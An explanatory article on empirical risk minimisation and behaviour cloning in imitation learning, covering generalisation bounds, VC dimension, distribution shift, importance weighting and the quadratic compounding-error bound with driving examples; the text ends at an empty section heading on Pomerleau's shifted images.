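# Empirical risk minimisation for learning from expert demonstrations, and where it fails

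## What are empirical risk minimisation and imitation learning?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle of choosing, from a fixed class of models, the one with the smallest average loss on the training data. Most supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, follows it in some form. Imitation learning means training a system to act from an expert's demonstrations. Engineers use it for cars, robots and text generation, largely because demonstrating a task is often much easier than defining a numerical score for how well it is done. The simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, is ERM applied to the expert's recorded decisions. ERM's mathematical guarantees assume that inputs during use come from the same source as those in training, but a system that acts affects its own later inputs, which can break this assumption.

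### A car that copies its driver

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a neural network to steer a car using recordings of people driving. Cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a recorder logged the driver's steering. By late March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in lane, sampled the video at ten frames per second, and paired each frame with the steering command at that moment. At that rate, even all 72 hours would give only about 2.6 million pairs.

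Each frame is an *input*, x, and the driver's steering command is its *label*, y. Bojarski and colleagues wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight (an infinite radius) is written as zero. A *model* is a function f that takes a frame and returns a command. The NVIDIA network had about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Each setting of these parameters gives a different function, and the set of these functions is the *model class*, F.

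A *loss*, L(y, f(x)), measures the gap between the label y and the model's prediction f(x). NVIDIA used the squared difference. Suppose the driver takes a bend with a radius of 50 metres, so the label is 1/50, or 0.02. If the network predicts 0.015, which corresponds to a gentler bend with a radius of about 67 metres, the loss on that frame is 0.005 squared, or 0.000025.

The *true risk* of a model is its expected loss over the whole distribution P that frames and commands come from:

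risk(f) = E[ L(y, f(x)) ], for (x, y) from P

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows P. The *empirical risk* is the average loss over the m training pairs, which anyone with the data can compute:

empirical risk(f) = (1/m) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), for i = 1, …, m

ERM picks the f in F that minimises the empirical risk, which it uses in place of the true risk. Training only approximates this, because the algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time and usually stops short of the exact minimum, while the theorems mostly concern the exact minimum.

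Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) set out the principle in essentially this form. It describes learning in terms of a generator that produces inputs, a supervisor who labels each input, and a learning machine that chooses from a set of functions. In NVIDIA's case, the roads and the weather are the generator and the human driver is the supervisor. Vapnik pointed out that least squares and maximum likelihood, both much older methods, are ERM with particular losses. For classification, the natural choice of loss is the *0-1 loss*, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The true risk is then the probability of an error, and the empirical risk is the frequency of errors in the training set.

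A strong assumption about the generator is that its examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. "Independent" means that knowing one example gives no information about any other, and "identically distributed" means that all of them, including those the model will meet in use, come from the same distribution P. Under this assumption, generalisation bounds limit how far the empirical risk can differ from the true risk. Vapnik's own application, recognising digits from the US Postal Service, fits the assumption fairly well, since misreading a digit had no effect on which digit came next. A network trained on 9,709 digits misread 5.1% of new ones, compared with roughly 2.5% for people.

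Video fits the assumption of independent examples less well. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, which is why Bojarski and colleagues avoided a higher sampling rate. Theorists of imitation learning usually address this by treating each whole drive, rather than each frame, as one independent example.

### States, actions and returns

Unlike a digit reader's answers, a self-driving car's actions affect the inputs it receives next. Describing this requires some extra vocabulary, mostly from reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and reward). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the current textbook definitions.

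A *state*, s, is the situation at one step. For the car, this is the camera frame, if we pretend that the frame contains everything relevant. An *action*, a, is what the system does in that state, such as a steering command. A *policy*, π, is a rule from states to actions. It may choose a single action for each state or give a probability π(a | s) to each possible action. The *expert*, π*, is the policy that produced the demonstrations, and the *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies the learner may choose from. A *trajectory* is one run of states and actions, and the *horizon*, H, is its length in steps. A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has a horizon of 600.

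The policy and the environment together determine how likely each trajectory is. The environment supplies the first state and then, after every action, the next state:

p_π(trajectory) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H)

The policy appears in this product once per step, so two policies that start from the same frame on the same road can produce very different sets of later frames.

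The *state distribution* of a policy, d_π, records which states it visits and how often. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it by taking the distribution of states at each step, when π has made all the earlier decisions, and averaging over the steps:

d_π(s) = (1/H) · [ Pr(s₁ = s) + Pr(s₂ = s) + … + Pr(s_H = s) ]

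Suppose a road is 100 steps long and bends after step 60. A human driver follows the bend, so every state in the driver's state distribution, d_π*, is on the road. A policy that always holds the wheel straight spends the last 40 steps in a field, so images of the field make up 40% of its state distribution.

What the user ultimately cares about is reward. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it can expect when it acts by itself:

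J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ], when π chooses every action

If the car earns one point for each step on the road, the human's return in the example is 100 and the straight-ahead policy's is 60. Gammelli and colleagues also include a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. Setting it to one gives the formula above.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, scale rewards so that the total for a trajectory lies between 0 and R, the *reward range*. If every step earns a point, R equals H and grows with the length of the drive. If only arriving earns a point, R is 1 however long the drive takes. Claims about how imitation scales with the horizon depend on whether R grows with H.

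The imitator observes the expert's states and actions but none of these rewards, and it tries to make the gap J(π*) − J(π) small. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy, not necessarily a good one, so an imitator that faithfully copies a bad driver has succeeded.

### Behaviour cloning

Suppose the learner has n trajectories from the expert. Behaviour cloning cuts them into nH state-action pairs, treats each state as an input and the expert's action as its label, and runs ERM. With the 0-1 loss, it picks the policy in Π that minimises

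(1/nH) · Σᵢ Σₕ 1{ π(sᵢₕ) ≠ aᵢₕ }

where i runs over trajectories, h runs over steps, and the term in braces counts 1 when the policy and the expert disagree and 0 when they agree. The corresponding true risk is the *per-step error*, ε: the average probability, over the states the expert visits, that the learner picks a different action from the expert. With ε at 0.01 and a horizon of 600, the learner would disagree with the driver about six times, on average, during a drive in which the driver kept hold of the wheel.

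Few people minimise the 0-1 loss directly. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general even for simple linear classifiers, and the loss has no slope for gradual training to follow. The usual substitute is the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Behaviour cloning then minimises

(1/nH) · Σᵢ Σₕ −log π(aᵢₕ | sᵢₕ)

The log loss is 0 when the policy gave the expert's action probability 1, 0.69 when it gave probability 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and infinite at 0. Minimising the log loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the policy under which the expert's recorded actions were most probable. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) defines behaviour cloning in these terms. The log loss also works for an expert who varies between several reasonable actions, since a policy minimises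 its expected loss by matching the expert's probabilities.

Steering angles are continuous, so a policy's angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, and the 0-1 loss is no use. *Ratatouille* (2025), a project on robots that move among pedestrians, gives the standard losses, which are log loss for discrete actions and mean squared error for continuous ones. If a policy outputs a normal distribution with mean f(s) and a fixed variance σ², its log loss is (a − f(s))² / (2σ²) plus a constant, so the same f minimises both log loss and mean squared error.

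Behaviour cloning applies to language models as well as vehicles. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on written demonstrations, is behaviour cloning with the log loss. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Accounts of the method's history usually start with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to drive a modified Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (1989) describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 artificial road images instead of copying a human driver. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

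Two years later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau used a human driver to train a network. The inputs were live camera images, and the desired output was the direction in which the person was steering. The network was tiny by present standards, with 960 input pixels, five hidden units and 30 output units for the steering direction. It learned in about five minutes of human driving, with some artificially shifted images added, and then drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed.

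### Two objectives

Behaviour cloning looks for a policy with low loss on the states the expert visits. The person who will ride in the car wants low loss on the states the learner will visit. Ross and colleagues write the two objectives next to each other. With ℓ(s, π) for the loss of policy π against the expert in state s, they are:

Behaviour cloning minimises E[ ℓ(s, π) ], for s from d_π*

The user wants to minimise E[ ℓ(s, π) ], for s from d_π

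The two differ only in their state distribution. The expert's distribution, d_π*, is the same for every candidate policy, while d_π changes with the candidate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction between ERM on the expert's states and ERM on the learner's own. A difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use is called *distribution shift*.

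NVIDIA trained a steering network to minimise squared error on frames from human driving, then tested its driving in a simulator. The simulator redrew recorded video as it would have looked if the network had been steering, and counted an intervention whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Each intervention was treated as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in ten minutes gave a score of 90% autonomy. On a real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads.

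That 98% comes from behaviour cloning with modified training data. Bojarski and colleagues added shifted and rotated views, with steering labels that led back to the lane, and deliberately included extra frames of curves, so their training inputs did not exactly follow the human drivers' state distribution. This difference can matter. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) gives an example in which the data come from a distribution other than the expert's, and lowering the cloning loss does not guarantee a smaller gap in return.

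How much the mismatch matters also depends on the policy class and on what help the learner can get. A problem is *realizable* if the policy class contains the expert and *misspecified* if it does not. A class of linear rules from pixels to steering commands, for example, would almost certainly not contain the expert. *Offline imitation* uses only a fixed set of demonstrations. In *interactive imitation*, the learner acts during training and the expert labels the states it reaches, as an instructor in the passenger seat might call out the right steering command while the network drives.

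## What does empirical risk minimisation guarantee on i.i.d. data?

If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the model class is small relative to the number of examples, ERM will probably pick a model whose true risk is close to the lowest in the class. The proof is short, and each step uses an assumption that demonstrations may not satisfy.

### Why a low training loss can mislead

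If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its empirical risk is an average of m independent losses, each with the model's true risk as its expected value. With enough data, this average settles near the true risk. The same argument does not apply to the model that ERM picks, because ERM picks it for having a low average loss on this particular sample.

Suppose a million models answer twenty yes-or-no questions, and each model's answers come from coin flips. Each model has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all twenty right, and the chance that at least one does is about 61%. If one did, ERM would choose a model with an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of 0.5.

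The problem is certain to arise when the model class is rich enough. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. Half of the papayas are tasty. A predictor that memorises every papaya in the training set and answers "not tasty" for all others makes no mistakes in training but is wrong about half of all new papayas. The textbook's remedy is to restrict ERM to a class of models that the learner chooses before seeing any data.

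### Uniform convergence

A class F has *uniform convergence* if, given enough data, the empirical risk is probably close to the true risk for every model in F at once, whatever the distribution P. ERM then probably picks a model whose true risk is close to the lowest in F.

Write emp(f) for the empirical risk of f, f̂ for the model that ERM picks, and f_best for the model in F with the lowest true risk. Suppose that every model's empirical risk is within t of its true risk. Then:

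risk(f̂) ≤ emp(f̂) + t ≤ emp(f_best) + t ≤ risk(f_best) + 2t

The middle inequality holds because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class, and the other two come from uniform convergence. The *excess risk*, risk(f̂) − risk(f_best), is therefore at most 2t.

### The bound for a finite class

To find t, start with one fixed model and a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of m independent losses strays from its expected value:

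Pr( |emp(f) − risk(f)| > t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mt²)

With 1,000 examples and t = 0.1, the right-hand side is about four in a billion.

The *union bound* extends this to the whole class. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any model in F is off by more than t is at most 2|F| · exp(−2mt²), where |F| is the number of models. For a million models, that is still only 0.004. Setting the expression equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

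excess risk ≤ 2t = √( 2 · log(2|F|/δ) / m )

For a million models, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, log(2|F|/δ) is about 17.5, where log is the natural logarithm. The bound is then about 0.19, so ERM's error rate is at most 19 percentage points above that of the best model in the class.

The bound depends on the class size only through its logarithm. Going from a million models to a trillion raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.25, and making δ a thousand times smaller instead raises it from 0.19 to 0.22. More data lowers the bound slowly, since halving it takes four times as many examples.

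The bound improves a great deal in the realizable case, where some model in F makes no mistakes at all. ERM's choice then has no training mistakes either, so it can be bad only if a bad model gets through the whole sample without an error. A model whose true error exceeds t gets one random example right with probability below 1 − t, and all m of them right with probability below (1 − t)^m, which is at most exp(−tm). Summing over at most |F| bad models gives |F| · exp(−tm). Setting this equal to δ gives:

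risk(f̂) ≤ log(|F|/δ) / m

With the same million models, δ and sample size, the bound for the realizable case is about 0.017, roughly a tenth of the general bound. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1,700 examples in the realizable case and about 350,000 in general.

The difference arises because a single mistake rules out a model when a perfect one exists, whereas ERM otherwise has to compare noisy average errors. Vapnik pointed out in 1991 that these averages fluctuate most for models with an error rate near one half, so the worst models largely determine the size of the general bound.

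### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Linear classifiers have real-valued weights, so their class is infinite and log|F| is useless. But they can label a finite set of examples in only finitely many ways. For example, a threshold rule labels a number 1 if it lies below some threshold and 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many thresholds, yet on 1,000 distinct numbers these rules produce only 1,001 of the 2^1000 possible labellings.

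A class *shatters* a set of points if its models produce every possible labelling of that set. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold gives the label 0 to the smaller of two numbers and the label 1 to the larger. It is 2 for intervals, 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and k + 1 for linear rules on k features. It often equals the number of parameters, but *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class of sine-based rules with one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

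If the VC dimension is a finite number v, Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings of m points to (em/v)^v once m exceeds v + 1, a bound that grows as a power of m instead of exponentially. The proof of uniform convergence then compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Only the labellings of the combined 2m points matter, so the union bound has finitely many cases. With v in place of log|F|, the excess risk is at most of order √((v + log(1/δ))/m) in general and, up to a logarithmic factor, (v + log(1/δ))/m in the realizable case.

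Vapnik's 1991 paper has an explicit version. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model's true error exceeds its training error by more than

√( ( v · (log(2m/v) + 1) + log(1/δ) ) / m )

For linear rules on ten features, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.27.

No such bound is possible when the VC dimension is infinite. For any sample size m, the class then shatters some set of 2m points, so the labels of the m points in the sample carry no information about the labels of the rest. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that for every learning algorithm and every m, there is a distribution on which some model in the class makes no errors, yet the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

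### When is ERM consistent?

ERM is *consistent* if its true risk converges to the lowest in the class as the sample grows. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives an example of a rule whose risk doesn't converge to the lowest. Suppose the right label is always 1, but noise flips 10% of labels, in training and in use. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example has no training error, but its true risk stays at about 0.18 however much data it has. Always predicting 1 has a risk of 0.10.

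Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the exact condition. As Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, states it, ERM with a bounded loss is consistent if and only if, for every t > 0,

Pr( max over f in F of [ risk(f) − emp(f) ] > t ) → 0 as m → ∞

This condition is one-sided uniform convergence, meaning that no model's empirical risk may be much lower than its true risk. Vapnik stressed that the condition concerns the worst model in the class, so any analysis of ERM's convergence must be a worst-case analysis. ERM is consistent under every possible distribution if and only if the class has finite VC dimension.

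Consistency means only that ERM's risk converges to that of the best model in the class. If every model in the class is poor, ERM returns a poor model however much data it has.

Outside classification and regression, uniform convergence is sufficient but not always necessary for ERM to succeed. Vapnik's equivalence relies on a strict definition of consistency, which he adopted to exclude trivial cases, such as a class in which one model beats all the others on every example. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues constructed less trivial problems in which ERM succeeds without uniform convergence, and others in which ERM fails but a different learning rule works. They proposed *stability* as the more general condition, which roughly means that small changes to the training set have little effect on the result.

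Classical bounds can be too loose to be useful for neural networks, even in ordinary classification. NVIDIA's steering network has 250,000 parameters. If each is stored as a 64-bit number, the class is finite, with at most 2^16,000,000 models. Even if all 2.6 million frames were independent and the loss lay between 0 and 1, the finite-class bound on excess risk would be about 2.9, although excess risk could not exceed 1. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks to read handwritten digits. As they added training data, the test error fell, but the more refined published bounds they computed rose. They also constructed problems in which the trained models have tiny test errors but every two-sided uniform-convergence bound is nearly vacuous.

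Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, favours bounds that give each model f a weight P(f) before seeing the data, rather than treating all models alike in the union bound. The term log|F| then becomes log(1/P(f)), which is small for a model that compresses to a short file. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used such weights to obtain informative bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Wilson concludes that decades-old theory explains much of what seems odd about deep networks. That may be too strong, since Nagarajan and Kolter found that closely related bounds also become nearly vacuous on their constructed problems.

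### What the proof assumes

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Applying Hoeffding's inequality, or multiplying to get (1 − t)^m | The examples are independent |
| Taking risk(f) as the expected loss on every example | All the examples come from one distribution, P |
| Averaging losses and comparing models by the result | The loss is bounded, and the learner fixes it in advance |
| Adding up failure probabilities over the class | The learner fixes the class before seeing the data |
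| Applying the result to new inputs | Those inputs also come from P, whichever model ERM picks |

Log loss has no upper bound, so it needs a different argument. The theorem concerns risk under P, and its proof does not use the assumption about new inputs. It is up to the user to make sure that the model's new inputs also come from P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, lists distribution shift among the topics that classical generalisation theory does not address.

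### Counting demonstrations

Frames from the same drive depend on one another, so the independent examples are whole trajectories. A trajectory's loss is the fraction of steps at which the policy and the expert disagree. This loss lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the per-step error ε. The sample size is therefore n, the number of trajectories, not nH.

The realizable proof carries over almost unchanged. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the policy class Π contains the expert. If a policy's per-step error exceeds t, it must make at least one mistake on more than a fraction t of trajectories, because no trajectory can contribute a loss above 1. Its chance of matching the expert on all n trajectories is therefore below (1 − t)^n. With probability at least 1 − δ, behaviour cloning then has

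ε ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

If Π does not contain the expert, the general bound applies instead, and ε exceeds that of the best policy in Π by at most √(2 · log(2|Π|/δ)/n).

Treating the steps as independent would make the bound on ε far too small. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 one-minute drives of 600 steps each, the bound is 0.017, or about ten disagreements per drive. If all 600,000 steps counted as independent examples, it would be 0.00003, or about one disagreement in sixty drives.

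A better proof can't recover the missing factor of H in general, because, as Foster and colleagues note, the 1/n rate is tight even when Π contains only two policies. Suppose that one drive in a thousand takes place in snow, and that the two policies disagree on every snowy frame and nowhere else. A sample of a thousand drives includes no snow with probability 37%, and the learner then has to guess between the policies. A wrong guess gives a per-step error of 0.001, which is 1/n, however long each drive lasts.

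Longer trajectories help if conditions change often enough along the way. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, describe a standard rule that N correlated examples are about as useful as N/τ independent ones, where τ is the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the process's state stops depending on where it started. If a car's surroundings changed completely every 30 seconds, a one-minute drive would be about as useful as two independent examples. The proof technique is to cut a sequence into nearly independent blocks and count them. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces it to work by Yu in 1994.

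Tu and colleagues also found that in linear regression, even without mixing, the worst-case error shrinks with the total number of steps as if all the steps were independent, once there are roughly as many trajectories as input dimensions. The trajectories must be non-degenerate, which roughly means that a typical trajectory varies in every direction that matters for prediction. The snow example violates this condition, because 999 drives in a thousand contain no information about snow.

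The same question of what to count comes up with text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treats each document as one independent example, because the tokens within it are correlated. Lotfi and colleagues later derived a bound that counts individual tokens, which gave them a far larger sample, but it covers only the contexts in the training data, with freshly drawn next tokens. The equivalent for imitation would be to ask the expert to act again on the recorded frames. An expert who always acts the same way in a given frame would repeat the recorded action, so the bound would give no information beyond the training loss.

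ERM's guarantee holds for demonstrations when the trajectory is the unit. The distribution P in the theorem is the expert's distribution over trajectories, so the figure of 0.017 applies to new drives by the human. The theorem does not cover drives in which the network steers.

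## Why does the guarantee fail once the learner acts?

The guarantee fails because a policy's actions determine which inputs it receives. Once the policy π̂ that ERM picked starts acting, its inputs come from its own state distribution, d_π̂, instead of the expert's. π̂ has a low error on the expert's states, but the theorem doesn't bound its error on any others.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple case in which a person drives a car around a video-game track and linear regression learns to predict the steering angle from the screen. The learned policy fails three or four times a lap, and more training data doesn't fix this. Overfitting isn't the cause, because the error on held-out frames is close to the training error. A linear policy is also good enough for the task, since one trained interactively hardly ever leaves the track. The held-out error doesn't predict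 the failures because the held-out frames come from the same human drives as the training frames.

Bagnell explains that a small steering error moves the car away from the centre of the road, where the images look unlike most of the training data. The policy is then more likely to make another error, which moves the car further out. *Compounding error* is the growth of loss with the horizon that occurs when early mistakes lead to states where later mistakes are more likely.

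Ross and colleagues point out two obstacles to the obvious fix, which is to minimise the loss directly on the learner's own states. First, when the environment is complex and unknown, nobody can compute d_π, and the only way to sample from it is to run π. Second, the objective is non-convex even when the loss in each state is convex, because changing the policy changes both the loss in each state and how often each state comes up. Gradual training can therefore get stuck short of the best policy.

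### Shift from an outside cause

Some kinds of distribution shift have a simple remedy. In *covariate shift*, the inputs have a different distribution in use, but the right label for any given input stays the same. If someone knows both distributions, they can correct for the difference by *importance weighting*, which statisticians usually credit to Shimodaira (2000). Each training example gets a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities:

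w(x) = p_use(x) / p_training(x)

The average weighted loss over the training distribution then equals the risk in use. Suppose wet roads appear in 10% of the training frames but in 50% of the frames where the car will drive. Wet frames get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and dry frames get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If a policy errs on 1% of dry frames and 10% of wet ones, its ordinary training error is 1.9%, but its weighted error is 5.5%, which matches its error rate in use.

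Weighting has drawbacks even here. In a sample of 1,000 frames, the 100 wet ones carry half the total weight, and by the usual measure the weighted sample is only as informative as about 360 equally weighted frames. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that large weights can make predictions unreliable. In simulations reported in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), ignoring the shift sometimes worked better than correcting for it with the true ratio. In practice the ratio also has to be estimated, and according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that it is either bounded or known exactly.

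In imitation, the ratio would be d_π(s) / d_π*(s). This ratio differs for every candidate policy, so estimating it requires running the learner. It also divides by zero in any state the expert never visits.

In the earlier example, the road bends after step 60 of 100 and the policy always holds the wheel straight. The frames before the bend get a weight of 1, and the human's frames on the bend get a weight of 0 because the policy never reaches them. The images of the field, where the policy spends 40% of its time, can't get any weight because they aren't in the data. On the remaining frames, the policy disagrees with the human only at the moment when it should start to turn. Its weighted error is about 1%, compared with about 40% unweighted, so the correction makes a terrible policy look good.

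*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) studies this kind of reweighting, using a simulator to find out which states the learner visits. It proves that the loss grows only in proportion to Hε if the estimate of the ratio is bounded. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* proposes DrilDICE, which reweights demonstrations without further interaction. It mainly targets mismatches caused by how people collected the data, such as biased sampling or incomplete trajectories. Reweighting suits this problem because the data contain the relevant states in the wrong proportions, but it can't supply missing states.

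The same feedback between a model and its data occurs outside imitation. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formulates it generally, with the data for a model with parameters θ drawn from a distribution D(θ) that depends on them. For example, if a bank charges higher interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, those borrowers may become more likely to default. In imitation, the expert's answer in a given state stays fixed and only the states shift, whereas in performative prediction the right answers can change too. One goal in this field is a *stable* model, which is the best model for the data it brings about. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any no-regret procedure, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, converges to stability. A stable model isn't necessarily the best overall, since a different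 model might bring about easier data.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a small per-step error can cost. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. If the learner's per-step error on the expert's states is ε, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ H²ε

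To prove this, let εₕ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step h of the expert's trajectory. The per-step error ε is the average of these probabilities, so ε₁ + … + ε_H = Hε.

Now imagine that the expert and the learner drive on two copies of the same road with the same luck, so that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. At any step h, there are two possibilities:

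- The learner has agreed with the expert at every step up to and including h. Both have then passed through the same states and taken the same actions, so they earn the same reward at step h.
- The learner has disagreed at least once. It could now be in any state, and ε puts no limit on its error rate there. But it can fall behind the expert by at most one point at step h.

The learner's first disagreement always happens in a state on the expert's trajectory, because the two cars are still together at that moment. By the union bound, the probability that it has happened by step h is at most ε₁ + … + εₕ. The expected loss at step h is therefore at most this sum, and adding up all the steps gives:

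J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Σₕ (ε₁ + … + εₕ) = H·ε₁ + (H − 1)·ε₂ + … + 1·ε_H

Each factor on the right is at most H, so the total is at most H · (ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H²ε. Sokolov's lecture slides, *Behavioral Cloning* (2018), contain a proof with the same two cases.

One factor of H is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps on which that mistake can lose reward. The second factor depends on how the task assigns rewards. If a whole trajectory can earn at most R, a mistake can lose at most R, and the bound becomes R·H·ε. For a drive that earns a single point on arrival, R is 1 and the bound is Hε.

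When every step earns a point, the bound is useful only with a lot of data. In the earlier example of a million policies and 1,000 one-minute drives, the limit on the per-step error was 0.017. The bound H²ε is then about 6,000 points, although a drive can earn at most 600. The bound gives no information once Hε reaches 1. Lowering the bound to 30 points, or 5% of the maximum return, would require an ε of about 0.00008, and guaranteeing that would take around 200,000 drives. If each mistake lost only one point, the bound would be Hε, and about 340 drives would be enough.

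### Examples that reach the bound

Suppose a road runs along the edge of a cliff, and the car earns one point for each step on the road. At each step, the learner turns the wrong way with probability ε. A wrong turn takes the car over the edge, and it earns nothing for that step or any later one. The bottom of the cliff is an *absorbing* state, meaning that no action leads out of it. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) gives the example of a bicycle that has tipped too far to avoid a fall.

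By step h, the car has gone over the edge with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^h. The expected number of lost steps is the sum of these probabilities:

Σₕ [ 1 − (1 − ε)^h ], for h = 1, …, H

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is about 4.9 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the road to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss, from about 4.9 to about 18.8 steps. The growth slows only when Hε is no longer small, because the car then usually goes over the edge early in the drive.

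The loss in the cliff example is only about half the bound, which is 10 for these numbers, because mistakes are equally likely at every step and late ones lose little reward. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example that reaches the bound exactly by putting all the risk at the start. Sokolov's version has three states. The expert starts in the first, moves to the second and stays there, so it never visits the third. The learner makes a mistake in the first state with probability Hε, which is 10% here, and then loses the reward for all 100 steps. Otherwise it copies the expert perfectly. Its expected loss is therefore 10% of 100 points, or 10, which equals H²ε.

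The first state makes up 1% of the states the expert visits, so the learner's per-step error is 10% of 1%, or 0.001. The learner always picks the wrong action in the third state, but those errors add nothing to ε because the expert never goes there.

Compounding doesn't require an irreversible disaster. Kääriäinen had already shown this in 2006 with a program that labels the items in a sequence one by one, using the previous label as a guide. Suppose that all the true labels are the same. During training, the program sees the correct previous label and gets the next one wrong with probability ε. In use, it sees its own previous label and normally repeats it. One error therefore switches the program to the wrong label, and it keeps repeating that label until another error switches it back. After h steps, the current label is wrong if the number of switches so far is odd, which has probability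 ½ · [1 − (1 − 2ε)^h]. Summing over the sequence gives the formula that Ross and colleagues quote:

expected mistakes = H/2 − [ 1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1) ] / (4ε) + 1/2

For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 4.7. That is slightly less than on the cliff, because a second error can undo the first. In a very long sequence, about half the labels are wrong. Sokolov compares this to machine translation, where a system learns to predict each word from the correct preceding words but later has to predict from the words it has produced itself. Researchers in that field call the resulting problem *exposure bias*.

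### Experts who act at random

Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) allows the expert to choose at random. Its learner watches passively, trains a separate classifier for each time step, and always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Here, ε is an upper limit, at every step, on the probability that the learner's action differs from the one the expert actually took.

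Syed and Schapire proved that, when rewards are at most 1 per step, the learner loses at most 2√ε · H² for any expert. They also proved a bound of 4εH³ + Δ, where Δ is the gap between the expert's return and the best possible return. Halving the first bound requires cutting ε to a quarter, but halving the main term of the second only requires halving ε. They concluded that the learner needs far fewer demonstrations to imitate a near-optimal expert.

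This comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the loss is at most H²ε for every expert, a bound never larger than either of theirs. Judah and colleagues noticed that an intermediate result in the paper already gives H²ε for deterministic experts. Another argument from the same paper extends this bound to random experts. A trajectory is good if the learner would have taken the recorded action at every step. By the union bound, at most a fraction Hε of the expert's trajectories are not good, and each of those earns at most H points. A deterministic learner produces every good trajectory at least as often as the expert does, since it takes each of its actions with probability 1. The learner's return therefore falls short of the expert's by at most Hε · H = H²ε.

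Syed and Schapire's intuition about good experts is still partly right. They describe an optimal expert who chooses at random between two actions in every state. Both actions must be optimal, so a learner that always takes the same one earns the full return, even though it disagrees with the expert half the time. With a worse expert, the rarer action may be the better one. Suppose an expert outside a gate chooses to open it with 1% probability at each step, and every step after that earns a point. Over 100 steps, this expert earns about 37 points on average. A learner that copies the expert's most common action never opens the gate and earns nothing, although it disagrees with at most 1% of the expert's choices.

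### Pomerleau's shifted images

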